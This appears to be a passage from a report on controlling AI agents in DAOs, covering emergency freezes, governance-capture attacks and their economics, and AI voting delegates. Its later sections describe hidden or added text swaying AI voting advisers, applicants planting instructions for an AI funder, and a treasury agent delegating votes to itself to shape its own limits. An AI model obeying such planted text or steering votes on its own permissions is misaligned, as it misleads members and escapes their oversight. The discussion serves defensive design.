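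*AgentCity* considers false alarms among language-model agents. Under its basic rule, three suspicious interactions within 19 minutes would stop any mission. To fix this, it proposes requiring five freezes to stop an agent with a very good reputation and three to stop a newcomer. A compromised agent with a good record would therefore have more chances to do harm. Each time people clear a stop, the system would also double the period over which it counts freezes, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. This seems counterproductive because, unless the threshold also rises, a longer period gives false alarms more time to add up.

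A check can also run before a transaction does. Elem and Talmon describe a system on the Linea network in which developers write down states that should never occur, such as a healthy account becoming open to liquidation in one transaction. The network's operator simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce such a state. A broad version of the liquidation rule would have blocked Aave's March update, but it would also block a correct price update when the market falls. Members would have to trust the operator to apply the rule.

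### Permissions that lapse

An expiry date on an agent's mandate, discussed earlier, also works without a guardian, but it depends on members turning out to vote on each renewal.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether a permission should also lapse when the agent changes, for example when its operator swaps the language model. A permission tied to a hash of the agent's complete state would detect every change but also lapse after many harmless ones. A permission tied to a list of the agent's tools would miss changes to its memory. Since the blockchain can't detect changes to an off-chain model, someone trustworthy would have to report them.

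The guardian's power can also expire, which isn't always good for safety. Balancer set an end date on the power to pause its pools so that eventually nobody would control them. That date had passed for the older affected pools by November 2025, so nobody could pause them. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such a power only after security milestones, such as a long period in which paid researchers find no critical faults.

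Lido's old system expired every year, and each renewal took a new contract and two votes. According to the forum proposal for its replacement, *CircuitBreaker*, this "inconvenience bomb" was meant to push members towards a permanent solution. Under CircuitBreaker's heartbeat, an inactive committee still loses its power, but an active one can now stay in place without another vote.

### Waiting periods and vetoes

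Another option is to delay an action so that somebody can cancel it, which is how members can stop a payload that would loosen an agent's limits. At ENS, a passed proposal waits two days, during which five of the eight members of its Security Council can cancel it. The council can't edit or start proposals or move treasury money (ENS, 2026). Its charter lets it cancel malicious proposals, such as those passed through bribery, but not ones that are merely unpopular.

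The council's power expires after two years unless members extend it, and in 2026 it nearly lapsed. In ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026), members cast 1.14 million votes for renewal and 3.86 million against. ENS's co-founder Nick Johnson, who voted against, controlled an estimated 3.26 million votes, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026). If he used them all, the renewal would have passed easily without him. He said he supported a renewal, but not with those council members. Members approved a new council, which includes Johnson, days before the old one's power ran out.

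DAO members can also hold the veto themselves. Steakhouse Financial manages vaults on Morpho and wants to change their settings without a vote each time. Under its *Launching Supervisor v2 and Migration Plan*, each vault's guardian is a DAO of its depositors, which can block a change during the waiting period. Members have to watch for bad changes, because a change nobody objects to goes ahead. The delay during which LlamaRisk could have canceled manual changes at Aave would have had the same weakness.

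### Three responses to one theft

At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, a thief took 116,500 rsETH, a token that represents staked ether, by forging a message between blockchains. The thief deposited most of it on Aave as collateral and borrowed other tokens against it. Three organisations then used emergency powers. The case provides exact times and two disputed halts, although it did not involve an agent bound by a vote.

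| Time since the theft | Who acted | What they stopped | State of affairs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 minutes | Kelp, which issues rsETH | Its own token contracts | The thief had borrowed about $236 million from three lending services |
| 77 minutes | Aave's guardian | New deposits of rsETH and new loans against it | Aave's main pool of wrapped ether was almost empty |
| 8 hours 53 minutes | Aave's guardian | New deposits and loans of wrapped ether in six markets | The pool had been empty for about seven hours |
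| About 58 hours | Arbitrum's Security Council | The thief's 30,766 ETH on Arbitrum | About $71 million was still there |

The first two times come from Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* and Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026). Kelp's pause came too late to stop the first theft but prevented at least one more, of 40,000 rsETH. Aave's first freeze was also well designed because it still let borrowers repay and liquidators act.

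Aave's second freeze is the more doubtful one. The guardian froze wrapped ether as a precaution against new borrowing. But Glassnode points out that the pool had already run out, so the main practical effect was to stop new deposits, the easiest way to refill it. Depositors who wanted to withdraw had to keep waiting. (Aave's own account dates this freeze a day later, which would make it even less useful.)

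Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) also recommended pausing a pool in which people stake wrapped ether to insure Aave against bad debt. Most stakers had already asked to withdraw. A pause of more than 22 days would cancel their requests and keep the money available to cover losses. A pause can therefore determine who bears a loss, even if nobody moves any money.

Arbitrum's council moved money by changing a core contract on Ethereum, using it to send a transaction as if the thief had signed it, and then changing the contract back, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The notice gives the time as 11:26 p.m. Eastern on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) came out almost a day earlier, so the freeze must have been on 20 April.

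Most replies on the forum approved of the result, but several people objected that Arbitrum had no published criteria for using the power. One pointed out that nine of the council's twelve members could apparently impersonate any address in the same way.

Only a vote could release the money, and that took weeks. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that members backed the release even though a US court order of 1 May restricted it. People with old court judgments against North Korea, the suspected thief, had claimed the money. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move USD71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that the court later let the vote and transfer go ahead, with the claim still attached to the money. In the discussion of Arbitrum's *[Constitutional] AIP*, members noted that Aave users were paying interest while the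 money stayed frozen.

The cost here grew every day, but Elem and Talmon's cost model treats the disruption from a halt as a one-time cost, however long the halt lasts. That assumption may fit an exchange that closes for three hours instead of one.

### Does a guardian give power back to a few people?

The main objection to a security council is that it is the kind of small group a DAO is meant to avoid. Relying on one can lead to large losses. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that attackers took over the administrative powers of the exchange Drift's Security Council on 1 April 2026 and stole $280 million. According to QuillAudits, two of five signatures were enough, and there was no timelock. BlockSec found that the attackers held signed instructions until they were ready, then used them to approve a fake asset as collateral, inflate its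 price and relax the limits on withdrawals.

Supporters of guardians have four main replies.

- **Give them power only to halt.** This is the best answer to theft. If Drift's council could only have stopped the exchange, the attackers couldn't have used it to relax the withdrawal limits. They could still have demanded a ransom to restart it. Sky abandoned its emergency shutdown partly because of the risk that somebody would trigger it maliciously. Arbitrum's council shows that the power to "freeze" can also include the power to move money.
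- **Make the power expire.** This prevents a forgotten committee from keeping its power, but renewal can become a habit. Lido's *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed prolonging a protection that it described as temporary. And at Balancer the power expired while the pools still needed it.
- **Require many signatures.** This suits a veto, since ENS's council has two days to collect five. It is less suitable for a freeze, when every hour costs money.
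- **Let members ratify the action later.** A vote can decide what happens to frozen money, but can't return the time people lost. If too few members vote, the result depends on what the contract does by default.

A participant in Lido's forum asked how long a decentralised service can justify an emergency shutdown that a few people control. The reply was "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond." An agent that can spend in the next block meets that condition, which is a strong reason to let somebody stop it. There is much less reason to let the same people do anything else, because none of the other decisions is so urgent.

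### A design for a treasury agent

Suppose a DAO's agent pays contractors from an account that the DAO controls. Its allowance holds up to \$50,000 and refills by \$50,000 a day. Its mandate lasts 90 days and caps total spending at \$1 million. A vote takes seven days: two for review, three for voting and two in the timelock. Members could authorise three kinds of freeze.

| Who may freeze | Condition | Length |
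|---|---|---|
| The account's own code | The remaining allowance falls below $10,000 | 24 hours |
| Any one of five guardians | Suspected fault; one use each until a vote renews it | 48 hours |
| Any three of the five | Suspected fault; one use until a vote renews it | 16 days from the first freeze |

The automatic freeze catches an agent that empties its allowance quickly. An attacker who knows the rule could keep the allowance just above \$10,000 and spend the refill, so the guardians still have to watch the payments. If one of them acts within two hours of the first bad payment, the earlier limit of about \$54,000 applies. If nobody notices, an agent spending at the maximum rate reaches its lifetime cap in 19 days.

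The 16-day freeze follows Lido's method. Members have four days to investigate and write the proposals. A first vote would end on day 9 and take effect on day 11. If it missed its quorum, a second vote could end on day 14 and take effect on day 16, when the freeze ends.

Members would vote on two separate proposals:

1. What happens to the agent. Members could revoke its permissions, restore them, or restore them with lower limits.
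2. What happens to the guardians. Members could renew the powers they have used or appoint other people. If this were in the same payload as the first decision, members might have to reappoint guardians they distrust in order to stop the agent.

If neither vote reaches a quorum, the agent's permission should end when the freeze expires. This lets three guardians turn a temporary halt into a revocation when turnout is low, which ERC-8226 avoids by separating the power to halt from the power to revoke. But otherwise, low turnout would restart an agent that may be faulty, and the DAO can grant the permission again if it ends.

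Contractors still need their money during the freeze. Members could let four of seven treasurers pay existing contractors by hand, up to \$100,000 per freeze. No treasurer should be a guardian, because a guardian who gained control of the payments by freezing the agent would have a reason to freeze it.

A single dishonest guardian could then delay the agent's payments by two days. All five, using their individual powers one after another, could delay them by ten days. Neither delay would do serious harm while the treasurers can make payments.

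The default should be different for an agent that protects loans from liquidation, because a 16-day halt could cost more than the fault. The freeze should block withdrawals and new borrowing but still let the agent repay debt and add collateral. If the votes failed, the agent should keep those two permissions.

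## Can someone capture the vote that controls the agent?

If a DAO's vote changes an agent's permission contract directly, a hostile majority can raise the agent's spending cap, add its own address to the list of payees or give the agent's role to another program. This is governance capture, in which someone gains control of a DAO's decisions and uses them against the other members. The operator could refuse these changes if the vote were only a request. A binding vote removes that power to keep the operator from ignoring the members, so the operator can't block an attacker who wins the vote.

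An attacker might prefer to work through the agent because members can easily recognise a proposal that sends the treasury to an unknown address. A proposal that lets the agent accept prices 5% below the market instead of 1% looks like maintenance, but if it passed, the attacker could trade against the agent.

### Who decides the votes

Few token holders vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese et al., 2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites an average turnout of about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% at traditional corporations. It also cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power.

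The most detailed evidence comes from Compound and Uniswap. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023), since extended to cover more than 370 proposals up to August 2024, found that three to five voters were enough to sway most proposals. An earlier version examined 99 executed proposals at Compound and found that the median number of voters needed to carry one was two. In November 2022 three investment firms held about 910,000 delegated votes at Compound, more than twice the 400,000 that a proposal needed.

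Half of Compound's proposals had at least 99.99% of votes in favour, so a few voters were enough to pass a proposal partly because hardly anyone disagreed. This doesn't mean that the largest voters act together. But a few voters could change an agent's permissions just as easily while nobody was paying attention.

*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) reports that Uniswap's largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, and the two largest together cast 65%. Concentration fell over the period but stayed high. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) reports that an average of 4.6% of all Uniswap tokens were used in each vote up to the end of 2022, barely more than the usual 4% quorum. At Compound the average was 7.7%.

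Newer data suggest that participation has narrowed further. DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025* reports that the number of proposals at Aave, Lido, Uniswap, Arbitrum, Balancer and Frax fell by 60–90% in a year. Median participation fell at all of them except Lido. The number of votes cast rose at all six, which suggests that more holders had delegated their votes.

Members often don't know who those delegates are. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper from March 2026, Born, Gati and colleagues couldn't identify about a third of the top voters at four DAOs, using data from 2022 and 2023. One person can also control several addresses, so even a count of three to five voters may be too high.

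### Attacks on DAO votes

In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan to gain enough votes to control Beanstalk, which issued a dollar-linked token. A flash loan must be repaid within the transaction in which it is borrowed. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. It counted votes at the moment of voting instead of using an earlier snapshot. According to RareSkills, which teaches smart-contract programming, it also had an emergency route that let a large enough majority carry out a proposal immediately. This route skipped the delay in which others could have objected.

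In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from, unknowingly approved a proposal that let an attacker take control of their votes. The attacker had said the proposal's code matched an earlier proposal, but had added a way to replace the code after the vote. The replacement code gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 legitimate ones. Estimates of the value taken range from under $1 million to about $2 million. Tornado Cash needed a check that the approved code matched its description and couldn't change afterwards.

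The Compound dispute of July 2024 is harder to classify. Members narrowly approved a grant of 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, to a vault linked to a large holder known as Humpy. Balietti and colleagues report that Humpy had accumulated tokens through several wallets, and that much of the community saw the vote as an attack. Supporters presented the vault as an investment for COMP holders. Humpy's side gave up the grant days later in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with holders. The timelock left time to negotiate this deal, but nobody outside the token vote had the power to cancel the proposal.

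In August 2026 Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, reported a proposal that could have exposed a DAO's $1.2 million treasury. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, the DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals, and Binance noticed the proposal with fewer than 48 hours left. Binance warned the project's team, other exchanges suspended deposits of the token, and members voted the proposal down. Binance hasn't named the DAO, so outsiders can't check its account.

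In July 2026, members of BonkDAO, which manages the treasury of the token BONK, voted on a proposal to transfer about 4.43 trillion BONK, worth some $20 million. The proposal was public for almost a week. Unlock Blockchain, a news site, reports that seven wallets voted and more than 18,000 eligible members didn't. The proposal got 882.38 billion votes, just over the 879.95 billion it needed. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that one address cast 99.9% of the votes. BonkDAO had no timelock, so the transfer could go ahead as soon as voting closed.

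Term Finance, a lending service, did have a timelock but still lost $8.47 million in an attack in August 2026. Its vaults are contracts that spread deposits across lending markets within limits that governance can change. No report mentions an AI model, but of these cases, this attack is the closest to the capture of an agent.

Changes by the vaults' managers had to wait seven days, during which depositors could veto them. But depositors could vote only after converting their shares into voting tokens, and almost nobody had. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* found that five veto proposals between August 2025 and June 2026 received no votes. Term also set the quorum as a fraction of the converted tokens, so one converted share could meet it. The attacker got about 91% of the votes in one vault by spending 0.5 ETH, and all the votes in five others by spending \$5 in each.

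The attacker then filed proposals whose titles made them look like vetoes and whose text urged holders to vote yes. The first transaction reduced the timelock to zero. According to Rekt's *Term Labs*, the attacker also added a strategy contract and gave it an effectively unlimited ceiling. The old limits and delay bound the managers, but a winning vote could remove both.

The largest depositor in the ether vault converted 2,837 shares into votes more than an hour after the attacker took the money. If that depositor had converted them before the attacker's vote, the attacker would have needed roughly \$7 million of shares to win.

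### When capture pays

Suppose an attacker needs $n$ votes at an average price of $P$ each and can resell the tokens afterwards at a loss of a fraction $\delta$. Fees come to $f$. If the attack has a probability $q$ of succeeding and the vote can reach assets worth $V$, capture pays when

$$qV > \delta nP + f$$

Capturing a vote costs much less than the price of the votes because the attacker usually gets most of the money back. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) estimates that the BonkDAO attacker used \$4.09 million of tokens and withdrew them after the vote. Unlock Blockchain puts the purchases at about \$4.4 million, and the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis puts them at \$8 million. The attack was profitable on any of these figures.

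A higher token price wouldn't have protected BonkDAO. The attacker needed about 1% of all BONK to win the vote, and the treasury held about 5%, so at any price the treasury was worth about five times as much as those votes. Any DAO whose treasury holds more of its own token than its quorum requires has this problem, unless enough members vote against the attacker.

The ratio can be much worse when members don't vote or the token is nearly worthless. In March 2026 someone bought 40 million governance tokens at the lending service Moonwell to push a hostile proposal past quorum. The tokens would have cost \$1,000 at the price before the purchase, but large purchases push the price up, and DL News reports that the buyer paid roughly \$1,800.

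| Target | Spent on votes | Value taken or threatened | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | about \$4.1 million | \$20.5 million taken | \$5 |
| Moonwell, March 2026 | about \$1,800 | \$1.08 million threatened | \$600 |
| Term Finance, August 2026 | about \$1,200 | \$8.47 million taken | about \$7,000 |

Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses, gives the price at Term as less than \$30. That figure excludes the 0.5 ETH, then worth about \$1,200.

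Buying control of a large DAO costs an outsider much more. *Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) found that about three addresses could decide many votes at the four DAOs it studied, but that buying enough tokens to do so would be extremely expensive. This is good evidence against a takeover by a stranger, but weaker evidence against one by insiders, who already have the votes and risk only a fall in the value of their tokens.

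#### An example with and without a fixed ceiling

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth \$1 each and a quorum of 4 million. An agent pays contractors from the DAO's \$20 million treasury through the allowance described earlier, which holds up to \$50,000 and refills by \$50,000 a day. Opponents usually cast fewer than 4 million votes. An attacker buys 4 million tokens for \$4 million and later resells them for \$3 million, so the votes cost \$1 million.

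A fixed ceiling is a limit that no vote can raise. Without one, the attacker raises the agent's allowance to \$20 million and makes their own address the payee. If the ceiling is fixed at the current allowance, the attacker can still change the payee but has to wait for the allowance to refill.

| Situation | Most the attacker can take | Attacker's gain after paying for the votes |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed ceiling | \$20 million | \$19 million |
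| Fixed ceiling, payments stop after 7 days | \$400,000 | Loss of \$600,000 |
| Fixed ceiling, payments stop after 19 days | \$1 million | Nothing |
| Fixed ceiling, payments continue for 60 days | \$3.05 million | \$2.05 million |

With the ceiling, the attack is profitable only if nobody stops it for more than 19 days. But the ceiling has to apply to the treasury's account, including payments that the DAO makes by vote. If it applied only to the agent, the attacker would ignore the agent and pass a payload that transfers the \$20 million directly.

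Members also need a way to stop the payments without winning the next vote, because an attacker who controls the DAO may be able to create more voting tokens. In October 2026, an attacker won control of Hifi Finance's DAO in a last-minute ballot, about \$1 million in collateral moved, and the attacker later created 25 million governance tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. In the example, a guardian outside the token vote could freeze the account.

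The calculation also leaves out profits made elsewhere. Balietti and colleagues describe a trader who bets that a governance token's price will fall and then votes for something harmful. Such a trader could profit even if the ceiling stopped every payment.

### Defences and their costs

Counting votes by token balances at an earlier block would have stopped the borrowed votes at Beanstalk, and it barely slows a vote. But such a snapshot might not have stopped BonkDAO's attacker. Unlock Blockchain reports that the attacker bought tokens in the days after submitting the proposal. A snapshot taken at submission would have excluded those tokens. However, The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal* reports that BonkDAO said it had identified wallets used to buy tokens beforehand.

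Snapshots can also exclude defenders' votes. Earlier in 2026, someone proposed replacing two core contracts of hyUSD, a Reserve token product that had been dormant for more than a year. Hypernative, whose software monitors Reserve's votes, reports that an alert went out immediately. Holders staked enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours. If the snapshot had come before the alert, the newly staked tokens wouldn't have counted. Waiting a day or two before the snapshot gives members time to gather votes, but it gives the attacker the same time.

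A timelock helps only if someone can act during the delay, and it slows the response to a faulty agent. Term's attacker could also cut the timelock to zero, so a DAO should adopt Morpho's rule that anyone shortening a delay must first wait out the existing one.

A committee's veto requires trust in the committee, which could also block a vote to revoke an agent. A veto held by members works only if they vote. At Term, the lack of interest that made votes cheap also left the veto unused. Automatically registering depositors' shares as votes would have helped more than adding another veto.

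Lido's dual governance lets depositors delay a passed vote by locking up staked ether in protest. The delay begins once they have locked up 1% of the staked-ether supply. At 10%, no vote can take effect until the objectors have had the chance to withdraw their ether, even if an attacker has bought every LDO token.

This works because each depositor has a claim on a specific amount of ether. Members of a treasury DAO often have no such claim, so they could leave only by selling their tokens, probably at a low price during an attack. Exit rights can also delay useful votes, including one to revoke an agent's role.

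Members who would not read the raw calls can read a published simulation, which shows what a payload changes on a copy of the network. At Term, a simulation would have shown that a supposed veto removed the delay. Simulating every proposal takes time, and a simulation becomes worthless if the code can change afterwards, as at Tornado Cash. Simulations also help only if members read them. At BonkDAO, one of the two listed actions was to send 4.4 trillion tokens to a named address, and members still ignored it.

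DAOs can also make votes more expensive to win. BonkDAO's 1% threshold was low, and a 4% quorum would have required about $16 million of tokens at the price Hypernative gives. But a higher quorum makes it harder to pass any vote, including one to remove a faulty agent. Locking tokens for months after a vote would force an attacker to hold them while the price fell, but it would also lock ordinary members' tokens. This approach is consistent with the model in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (*Management Science*, 2026), in which a large holder does less damage to a DAO's growth when the token is hard to sell and incentives are long-term.

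A fixed ceiling is the only one of these defences that limits the loss after an attacker has captured the vote. It is also the least adaptable. At the rate in the example, moving the $20 million treasury to a better account would take 399 days, and an unexpected bill for $500,000 would have to wait at least nine days. Members can't vote to make an exception, because an attacker could pass the same vote.

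Members could instead let the ceiling rise slowly. If a vote could raise it by no more than 20% every three months, four successive votes would roughly double it. An attacker who won a vote could add only $10,000 to the daily refill at first, while a growing DAO could plan ahead. The rule has to be in code that no vote can replace. If members can vote to upgrade the account's contract, they can remove the ceiling, and so can an attacker who captures the vote.

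### The dispute over token voting

In January 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued that DAOs had come to mean treasuries controlled by token holders' votes, a design he considered inefficient and vulnerable to capture. He wanted more DAOs, but with better privacy for voters and fewer decisions for each member. He also criticised oracles that depend on token votes, since an attack on one can't cost more than the total value of its token. The same limit applies to an agent bound by token votes. If the agent controls $200 million and the DAO's tokens are worth $50 million, the DAO can't rely on the price of votes to protect the money.

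Defenders of token voting reply that it gives power to people who lose money when they decide badly. Balietti and colleagues describe this as an advantage of DAOs over companies run by managers who don't own them. The DL News report counts more predictable decisions as a benefit of the shift to professional delegates, though it warns about capture. A pseudonymous adviser called Ogle asked whether the BonkDAO theft wasn't "just a functioning DAO". Hypernative called the vote an attack but blamed BonkDAO's settings, not DAOs in general.

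The defenders' case is stronger for large DAOs with active delegates, where outsiders would have to spend a great deal to capture a vote. Their argument about incentives is weaker when the voter can resell the tokens immediately or already has a larger opposing interest. BonkDAO's attacker held the tokens for days and had no reason to care about their value a year later.

Before members widen an agent's limits, they can compare the price of buying as many votes as carried recent proposals with the total value that a passed vote could reach, including users' deposits. They should repeat the comparison when the token's price falls, because the votes become cheaper while the agent may still control as much money as before.

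## Are the rules still set by people when AI agents take part in the vote?

A vote binds an agent to whatever rules pass, including rules that other agents drafted, recommended or voted for. Little of this happens yet. Shen, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025, since updated with data to September 2026) that agents in DAO governance "remain largely a blueprint". The evidence so far comes mostly from replays of old votes and small tests on shareholder proposals.

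### Summaries, drafts and checks

An agent can influence a vote without voting. If members read an agent's summary instead of a long proposal, anything the summary leaves out probably won't affect their votes.

Agents can also draft proposals. *AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that turns a request in ordinary language into a payload. Members who can't program could use it to propose a lower spending cap for an agent, but they couldn't check the payload themselves.

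Agents may be most useful for comparing a payload with its description, since few members read the raw calls. No study seems to have measured how often models catch a mismatch. The closest evidence comes from tests of finding faults in contracts, where results vary widely. Xia and colleagues cite one auditing system that reached 98% accuracy in its developers' own test, and a study in which other models reached 60% on 108 contracts with known faults.

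Several checks can also miss the same mistake. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell lost \$1.78 million after a wrong setting valued a token at \$1.12 instead of about \$2,200. Xia and colleagues write that an AI review tool, human reviewers and reportedly an outside auditor had all looked at the change.

### Buterin's proposal and Near's AI delegates

In February 2026, a month after criticising token voting, Vitalik Buterin proposed that DAO members use personal AI agents to vote. He argued that members don't have the time or expertise to judge thousands of proposals, so they hand their votes to delegates, who accumulate power (Yellow, *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*). Each member's agent would handle routine votes and flag only key issues for the member to review (CoinDesk, 2026).

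Buterin doesn't want AI to replace human decisions. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him calling "AI becomes the government" dystopian. He earlier warned that if an AI allocated funding, applicants would hide instructions telling it to give them all the money wherever they could, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. Personal agents would face the same trick, but an attacker would have to fool many agents instead of one. That protection is weak if most of the agents use the same model.

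The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, is developing AI delegates. House of Stake, Near's governance organisation, plans to make AI a "first-class participant" in its third phase, with agents representing the preferences of thousands of stakeholders. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Near Foundation Plans AI Delegates to Solve DAO Voter Apathy* describes a "digital twin" that learns a member's preferences and votes accordingly. The delegates will serve large groups first, and critical decisions will still need people, according to CoinCentral's *Near Foundation Unveils AI Delegates to Boost DAO Voting Participation*. Near's members would have to decide whether a change to an agent's permissions counts as critical.

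*QOC DAO* (2025) goes much further. In its final stage, agents modelled on a DAO's stakeholders score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the total score decides the result without human review. People would still choose the criteria, but if one were financial prudence, agents would decide whether a larger allowance for another agent was prudent.

### How an agent could help decide its own limits

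A treasury agent might be able to vote with the DAO's own tokens. If its role lets it call `delegate` on the governance token, it could assign the treasury's votes to itself. At a DAO like BonkDAO, those votes would be more than enough to pass a proposal. A DAO can prevent this by leaving `delegate` and `castVote` out of the agent's role and letting it send governance tokens only to listed payees.

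Indirect influence is harder to prevent. Members' voting agents might run on the same model as the treasury agent and share its blind spots. If that model tends to accept a larger budget whenever the explanation sounds reasonable, the treasury agent may request one and the voting agents may approve it, even if the agents don't cooperate.

Suppose nine delegates have equal votes, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful change. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five approve it is

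$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{9-k} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2%. If all nine use one model and always make the same mistake, the chance is 20%. Real delegates would probably fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and information would differ.

Xia and colleagues list collusion between agents to manipulate governance as "completely unexplored". They also point out that no framework establishes who is liable if an agent's vote causes a loss.

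### AI votes compared with human votes

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. The software collected each proposal's text, the forum discussion, the voting record and market data. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then chose the option it rated best for the organisation's long-term growth.

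The model matched the actual result on 92.5% of proposals, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Results varied a great deal by type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | AI matched the result | People matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, asks for a protocol change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Two options, other | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| More options, asks for a protocol change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
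| More options, other | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

The human figures in the table average about 88%, so the model's lead depends heavily on how one counts the voters. Most results were also easy to predict, since the winning option typically had 99% of the votes. A group of AI voters would matter most in close votes, but in the 156 closest, where the winner had 60% or less, the model matched only 54.2% of the results.

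The model still matched 91.7% of results when it had only the information available at the start, so the running vote count doesn't explain its success. But these were old proposals, and some of the results may have been in its training data.

Matching the result also doesn't show that the model voted well. On two-option proposals, the DAO's token price rose after 46–52% of the model's choices and 46–48% of the DAOs' actual decisions, which gives little reason to think the model chose better than the members did. Capponi and colleagues also didn't rewrite any proposals to mislead the model, so the experiment doesn't measure how it would respond to an attacker.

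A personal agent has to match one member's votes instead of the majority's. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students voted on ten shareholder proposals and later trained agents by talking to them. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and matched 62% of their students' votes, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten. One of their students had asked for harder questions and the other had made the agent argue, but two successes are too few to show that either method works.

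The agents then voted on three of the most divisive proposals and could buy and sell votes with tokens. One voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many paid other agents that already agreed with them. The tokens had no value outside the exercise, so it is only weak evidence of how agents would trade votes for real money.

The evidence that models can learn preferences from large samples is better. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilian volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 during the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumed people always preferred their own side's policies. The models also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted.

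### Can the text of a proposal sway an AI voter?

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who founded Free Systems (Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*), tested an AI adviser on shareholder votes. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes how the adviser, based on Claude Opus 4.5, recommended voting against a proposal at Microsoft, in line with his own views. He then added text that the model could see but people couldn't, with claims about who supported the proposal, and the adviser changed its recommendation.

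Hall also set up an adviser on Claude Sonnet 4 to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Most attempts to reframe the proposals did not change its recommendations, but one recommendation changed after Hall added a visible section claiming that large investors supported the idea.

These tests show that such manipulation is possible, but Hall gives no success rate. Hall also found that current models often detect hidden text, and newer ones may do better. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 experiment in Britain to study similar attacks on AI-written statements of a group's consensus. Gudiño-Rosero examined how the attacks' success varies with the balance of opinion and the style of argument, and tested defences including attack detection and further training.

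The wording of an AI voter's instructions can also change its vote. Small wording changes in Hall's instructions noticeably changed how often the adviser agreed with ISS. In one example in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a model given the same voter's biography changed its vote when told to act as a "trustee" instead of a "delegate". If a company supplies the instructions for thousands of members' agents, its wording could affect more votes than most large token holders control.

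### Which remedies can a contract check?

A contract can see which address voted and what a payload contains, but not whether a person or a model made the decision.

| Remedy | What a contract can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Bar agents from votes on their own permissions | Whether a listed agent's address is voting | Unlisted addresses, and people who follow the agent's advice |
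| Cap the voting power of AI agents | The total votes of registered agents | Which other voters are agents |
| Require human confirmation for wider permissions | Whether the required keys signed | Whether people signed, or understood the change |
| Require proof of personhood | Whether a valid credential accompanies the vote | Whether its owner gave it to an agent |

Barring the treasury agent's own address is easy and worth doing, but a similar agent voting for an ordinary member would escape the rule.

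Xia and colleagues express a cap on AI voting power as a condition called "bounded influence":

$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{AI}} w(a,s) \leq \tau \sum_{p \in \mathcal{A}_{all}} w(p,s)$$

Here $w$ is a participant's voting power in state $s$, $\mathcal{A}_{AI}$ is the set of AI voters, $\mathcal{A}_{all}$ is the set of all participants, and $\tau$ is the largest share that the DAO allows AI voters to hold. They found no DAO that enforces this condition. To enforce it, a DAO would need to distinguish AI voters from people and stop one agent from voting under many identities, and no current standard guarantees either.

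Low turnout creates another problem. Suppose a DAO has 100 million votes in total and sets $\tau$ at 5%. Its AI agents may then hold 5 million votes. If people cast only 4 million, the agents can decide the result without breaking the condition. A DAO could instead apply the limit to the votes cast. If people cast $H$ votes, the agents could then cast at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}H$$

If agents were limited to 25% of all votes cast and humans cast 4 million, agents could cast about 1.33 million. But members would have a reason not to register their agents, since only registered agents would count towards the limit.

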